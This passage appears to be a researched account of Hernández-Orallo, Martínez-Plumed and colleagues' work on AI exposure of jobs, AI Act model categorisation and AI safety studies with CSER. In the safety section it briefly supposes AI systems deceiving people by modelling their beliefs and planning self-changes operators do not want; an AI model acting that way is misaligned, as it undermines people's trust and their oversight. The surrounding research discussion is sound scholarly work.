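The conference paper uses the framework to identify the tasks that current AI research could affect. The highest-ranked tasks involve reading letters, bills and articles, or learning and solving unforeseen problems, while the lowest-ranked need steady hands and dexterity. The paper also uses the framework in reverse, starting from an occupation to identify the benchmarks that would need more research for AI to affect it.

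The matrix *W* records which abilities each task requires, and the matrix *R* records which abilities each benchmark requires. The vectors *b* and *t* list the research intensities and the task intensities. The product *WRb* gives the effect of research on tasks, and *t*ᵀ*WR* gives the benchmarks that a job calls for. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divided the weight of each task and each benchmark among the abilities it requires, because they assumed that combining abilities takes more effort.

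The team found very low correlations between the benchmarks that jobs call for and those that AI researchers were working on. Visual and auditory perception and sensorimotor interaction, where AI seemed to be advancing fastest, ranked near the bottom in all nine occupations the team examined in detail.

The same calculation can simulate a change in research. For instance, a funder could raise the intensity of benchmarks for social interaction and see which occupations would move up. The team put the model online for this purpose and described its main merit as "not being predictive, but being prescriptive". The model can show where research is missing, but not whether more research would succeed. It also assumes that engineers could easily combine separate abilities in one system, which was far from true of the specialised systems of the time.

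### What the scores leave open

Tolan and colleagues accept that research effort is not the same as progress, because breakthroughs do not always come where most people are working. But they argue that nobody can predict progress directly, and that effort is a sensible guide to where AI may matter in the short and medium term. They also note that researchers give less attention to solved problems than to those that seem close to a solution. This is a more serious difficulty than they allow, since an ability AI already has could score low just when employers are ready to use it.

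Exposure also does not mean that a job will disappear. The authors expect AI to transform more occupations than it replaces, and point out that employers must also consider wages, the cost of reorganising work and the demand for what they sell. Income inequality may narrow if AI replaces well-paid workers, or widen if it makes them more productive. The working paper's "AI impact score" became the more cautious "AI exposure score" in the journal article.

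When the article appeared, firms had adopted too little AI for the team to test the ranking against real changes in employment, so they compared it with three other rankings of occupations. The rank correlations were 0.31 with the scores of Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who rated how well tasks suit machine learning; 0.37 with those of Michael Webb, who compared job descriptions with patents; and 0.46 with those of Felten and colleagues, who also used benchmarks. The ranking agrees only loosely with the other three, and even close agreement would not prove any of them right.

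The scores are based on research intensities from 2018, before large language models dominated the field. Over the previous decade, comprehension's share of research had fallen slightly, while visual processing's had grown. By 2021 Tolan and colleagues already recognised that the new language models might change the results for comprehension and communication. The ranking is now best read as a record of where AI research was heading in the late 2010s.

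### Monitoring AI for the Commission

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Gómez also worked together for AI Watch. In 2020 they published a method for monitoring how AI evolves and a report that applied technology readiness levels to AI. These levels rate a technology's maturity, which research intensity does not measure, on a nine-step scale from a basic principle to a system proven in use. An article on the same subject followed in *Telematics and Informatics* in 2021. A revised report in 2022 had six more authors, including Luis Merino and Fernando Caballero, whom Gómez had listed as partners from Pablo de Olavide University.

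The three also presented the AIcollaboratory, an open repository of benchmark results that supplied data for the jobs study. UPV had its own grant for a "collaboratory" to evaluate, compare and classify AI, so university money also helped fund this part of the work. The jobs study's six authors all contributed to a 2021 JRC report on the future health and care workforce.

### From jobs to the AI Act

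The list of 14 abilities was later used in EU law. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The JRC began an internal study of these provisions after EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The study included two external experts and led to a 2024 report with Hernández-Orallo as first author. The JRC then ran a pool of 15 external experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and the pool produced six reports.

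*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), by Burden, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, proposes a way to decide whether a model meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Gómez and David Fernández Llorca of the JRC edited it. The framework uses the four of the 14 abilities judged most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

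They measure these abilities with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a collection of more than 16,000 test questions. A language model rates how much of each ability every question demands, following written criteria that human reviewers have checked. An evaluator then gives the questions to the AI model being tested. The model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, excluding questions that demand more of some other ability. ADeLe therefore measures what a model can do, whereas the jobs study measured how much research surrounds a benchmark.

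The evaluator can average a model's levels or require a pass in most abilities. The averages were 0.57 for OpenAI's early model Babbage-002, 2.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.90 for GPT-4o and 5.33 for o1. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to policy makers but discuss values from about 3 to 4.5. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that a threshold of 4 would include, although its average in their table is 3.90.

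A larger problem is that any threshold in the suggested range would exclude a model that the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, appear to include. Under the recitals, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Llama 3.2 1B is about that size but averages only 1.61.

Burden and colleagues also want to tie the scale to human performance, so that level 3, for example, means a question that one person in 1,000 can answer. At level 5, researchers would need to test about 100,000 people to expect one correct answer, so the team suggests estimating the upper levels from easier questions and from experts' results.

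In a companion report, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, the same four authors (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considered how much a company must alter a model before it should count as a new one. They proposed either comparing the model's abilities and answers before and after the change, or using indirect measures such as the computing power and data used to make the change. They again found it hard to set a threshold, and called for experiments on how well the indirect measures predict changes in behaviour.

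When it announced the six reports, the Joint Research Centre (2025) said the experts' work had informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers have duties under the Act. The experts contributed through a public consultation, and the reports carry the JRC's usual disclaimer. Their influence on the guidelines is not evidence that the Commission adopted the four-ability test.

These were external studies for the JRC, with Gómez as editor. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version for a workshop in December 2025, is a joint paper between the JRC and Valencia, with Gómez and Fernández Llorca among the co-authors.

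## AI safety and benchmark studies with Cambridge, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed wrote three studies with researchers at CSER in Cambridge. Two were about AI safety, the field that studies the dangers and harmful effects of AI. The third was about the research groups that compete on benchmarks. Gómez did not co-write any of them, and the Commission took part through Martínez-Plumed. HUMAINT supported his work on the first study, and AI Watch supported his work on the last. The JRC lists the other study among its own publications.

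Hernández-Orallo had spent the academic year 2017–2018 on sabbatical at CFI, according to CFI's profile *José Hernández-Orallo*. The Spanish education ministry and the Valencian government paid for research stays there. Ó hÉigeartaigh held posts at both CFI and CSER.

### The Paradigms project

Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could adapt to as wide a variety of situations as people can. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* lists both as principal investigators. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on large-scale risks from technology, funded the project. Its 2023 page on the project, which has the same title, gives a recommended grant of $220,000. The page lists only Hernández-Orallo as investigator and places him at the University of Cambridge,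 although his chair was in Valencia.

The project asked three sets of questions:

1. Should researchers define generality by tasks, by goals or by dominance over other systems? How does it relate to capability, computing resources and risk?
2. Is it safer to build a general system with limited capability or a narrower one with more? What does the choice mean for the efficiency and risks of automation?
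3. Instead of imagining an explosion in performance, can researchers think of AI as growing in breadth? Would that help them find safe ways to develop more powerful systems?

Generality here means the range of tasks a system can handle, not how well it performs them. A translation program may be excellent at its one task, while a household assistant has to cope with more and more tasks. The researchers asked whether the assistant's versatility brings risks that a translation program does not have.

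John Burden, a computer scientist finishing a doctorate at York, joined as the project's postdoctoral researcher in July 2020. That August, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposed measuring generality, capability and control as separate quantities. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah explained capability as a system's expected performance over many tasks, generality as how well that capability is spread across them, and control as the degree to which the system acts reliably and deliberately.

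Suppose two systems each solve half the problems in a test covering ten fields. One solves every problem in five fields and none in the rest, while the other solves half the problems in every field. They are equally capable, but the second is more general. A single score for "intelligence" would not show this difference or any resulting difference in risk.

The same grant, which was for a CSER project, probably also supported a HUMAINT conference paper on jobs, though nobody from CSER took part in that research. UPV's record of the paper, by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists a Future of Life Institute grant for Hernández-Orallo, numbered RFP2-152. Two of the Cambridge studies give that number for Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh jointly. The institute's page has the project's title but no number, so the match is not certain, but the same two people are unlikely to have shared a second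 grant from the same funder at the same time.

### What makes a system safe or unsafe

The first joint study, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), listed features of AI systems that might affect their safety. According to its funding note, HUMAINT supported Martínez-Plumed, under the same expert contract that paid for some of his work on jobs. This is the clearest case of HUMAINT money going into a paper with CSER authors.

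Safety researchers usually studied one problem in one kind of system. For example, they studied interruptibility, meaning whether an operator can halt a running system, in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted developers to see how their design choices create or remove such problems.

The survey begins with features that researchers already knew or strongly suspected to matter. For example, a system that runs for a long time without a reset can learn from long-term patterns but also has more time to drift from its specification. A system with a model of itself can plan changes to itself that its operator may not want.

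The survey then covers features whose importance was less clear, such as the timing of a system's interactions with its environment. Most safety research on reinforcement learning assumed that the system and its environment take turns. Animals live in a world where events can happen at any moment, and robots will too, so results that assume turn-taking may not apply there.

Many features can make a system both safer and more dangerous. A system that models people's beliefs and intentions can anticipate what they will do, which helps it avoid harming them but could also help it deceive them. Limiting the computations a program can perform prevents it from running forever, but also limits what it can do. The survey supports these points with argument and examples, not experiments, and does not present its list as complete. It identifies possible gaps in safety research but does not measure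 their size.

### Safety research about five years behind

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues next tried to measure them in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), which they presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge joined the four researchers who wrote the survey.

The authors distinguished techniques from artefacts. A technique is a way of building AI, such as a neural network or a planning method. An artefact is the kind of system that results, such as an agent, a swarm or a "dialoguer", which holds conversations. The distinction matters because the same technique can produce artefacts with different risks. For example, a robot steered by a neural network can knock someone over, a risk that a question-answering system doesn't pose even though its network may have much the same design.

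The team defined 14 categories of technique and 10 of artefact. They compared how much attention each received in AI safety and in AI as a whole, using research and media documents from AITopics, the archive that also supplied the document counts for the jobs study. According to Shah's summary, safety research on a paradigm began about five years after the paradigm emerged, and it tended to neglect paradigms that were not dominant. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* concludes that safety research is "not sufficiently anticipatory", according to the JRC's repository entry.

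The team defined safety research as anything that addressed possible real-world problems with AI. This broad definition should have made safety work easier to find, so an overly strict search is unlikely to explain the delay. But document counts measure attention, not the quality of the work or whether its results apply to other kinds of system.

Shah doubted that the neglect was a mistake. A dominant paradigm that accounts for half of AI research might account for 80% of the systems people eventually use, and would then deserve most of the safety research. Predicting the next dominant paradigm is very hard, so it could be more efficient to wait for one to emerge and then move researchers to it, even if the move takes five years. The danger of waiting depends on how quickly a new kind of system spreads, because until researchers move, people will be using systems whose risks few have studied.

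Safety researchers have since turned to the systems now in use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out research priorities, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents has ten principles, including human oversight, stability among multiple agents and interruptibility. Agents were already one of the ten artefacts in 2020, but safety researchers now treat them as a separate subject. This is closer to Shah's strategy of following the dominant paradigm than to the wider coverage that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted. Because the *Consensus* is a list of priorities, it cannot show whether the five-year delay has shortened.

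### Who breaks benchmark records

The last of the three studies was about the people who build AI systems rather than the systems themselves. *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (Barredo, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) was a first version, presented at a workshop in September 2020. The full version, *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2021 and analysed 25 benchmarks and about 2,000 results. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote both versions.

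The results came from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark scores and the papers behind them. The team used those papers to identify the researchers and institutions responsible for each score. They grouped these researchers and institutions into communities based on more than co-authorship, so two people could belong to the same community without having written a paper together. The study cites a method by Aaron Clauset, Mark Newman and Cristopher Moore for finding communities in large networks, which identifies groups whose members have more links with one another than chance would produce. The team then tested several hypotheses about how communities respond to their own successes and those of their rivals.

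Communities were more likely to improve on the best score so far if they were hybrid, spanned several institutions and kept at the problem. AI Watch explains "hybrid" as including both universities and companies. A later study, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), summarised the result similarly and added that these communities also dominated the large jumps in performance. Setting a record was a turning point for many members of a community.

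The result does not prove that universities and companies do better because they work together. Communities that persist have more chances to break a record. Successful groups may also attract corporate partners, which would make the partnership a result of success as well as a cause. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their results do not extend beyond the popular machine-learning benchmarks they selected, although other researchers could apply the method to robotics or other parts of AI.

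*AI research*, a June 2021 news article from the Commission's AI Watch, reported that the presence of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook made a community more likely to beat existing scores. It warned that careers and funding increasingly depend on benchmark results, and that very fast progress may mean researchers are fitting their systems to the test. Its "main conclusion" was that breakthroughs need to be measured in several ways, not only by whether they beat a benchmark. The recommendation is sensible, but the study's abstract does not mention it and concentrates on which communities succeed.

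### Benchmarks in company announcements

By 2025, AI companies had much more say over which results the public saw. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released that year. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Only a few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

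Companies also wrote more of the tests. Baack and colleagues recorded where the authors of the highlighted benchmarks worked:

| Benchmarks highlighted by | Published | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | Any year | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| All 11 developers | 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | Any year | 52.3% | 38.2% |
| Western developers | 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% |
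| Chinese developers | Any year | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Chinese developers | 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at who achieved the best scores on tests that many groups shared, whereas Baack and colleagues looked at which tests developers chose to advertise and who had written them. The later figures therefore neither confirm nor refute the finding about hybrid communities. They do show that the earlier method would be harder to apply to these announcements, because researchers can't track competition for the best score on a test that only one competitor reports.

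Baack and colleagues concluded that companies now highlight benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to support scientific comparison. Their evidence covers a single year and leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often report further tests. Developers may therefore have more results in common than their announcements include.

### How HUMAINT and CSER were connected

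AI Watch described the 2021 study as the JRC's joint work with the University of Cambridge, UPV and the University of Oviedo. "Joint work" here refers to co-authorship, not an agreement between institutions. The funding note lists AI Watch as supporting Martínez-Plumed and does not mention HUMAINT.

One event, the workshop "Evaluating Progress in AI" (EPAI 2020), connected HUMAINT and CSER directly. Gómez and Ó hÉigeartaigh organised it with Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Giuditta De Prato of the JRC. The call for papers from EPAI 2020 (2020) lists Ó hÉigeartaigh under CSER and puts Tolan and Whittlestone on the programme committee. CSER advertised the call in *Deadline for paper submissions*.

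The organisers had planned to hold the EPAI 2020 workshop in Santiago de Compostela on 30 August, but the pandemic moved it online and to 4 September. The programme included Barredo's talk on benchmarks and one by Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone on warning signs of transformative AI. Gómez chaired a session and closed the workshop. The call and the programme do not name HUMAINT as an organiser, so the workshop is evidence that HUMAINT's leader worked with a CSER researcher, but not that the two bodies had a formal partnership.

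SafeAI, a workshop held in New York on 7 February 2020, is weaker evidence. CSER (2020) lists it among its activities and names Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo as co-organisers. The opening slides from SafeAI 2020 (2020) name six more, from institutions including the Future of Life Institute and Lockheed Martin, but none from the JRC. The workshop was not a HUMAINT event, although a conference in the same city that weekend included HUMAINT's jobs paper.

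None of the project pages, funding notes or workshop programmes mentions a formal agreement or staff exchange between HUMAINT and CSER. Apart from the 2020 workshop, the two were connected through Hernández-Orallo, who shared a project and a grant with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Martínez-Plumed, who linked the JRC to the papers.

The 2021 study appears to be the last paper that JRC staff wrote with CSER researchers. Seven JRC researchers, including Eriksson, Purificato and Gómez, later wrote *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* on the same subject without Cambridge. But Burden, whom CSER had hired for the Paradigms project, and Hernández-Orallo helped write the 2025 reports for the JRC on general-purpose AI. According to UPV, Hernández-Orallo is now also director of research at CFI and a member of the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act.
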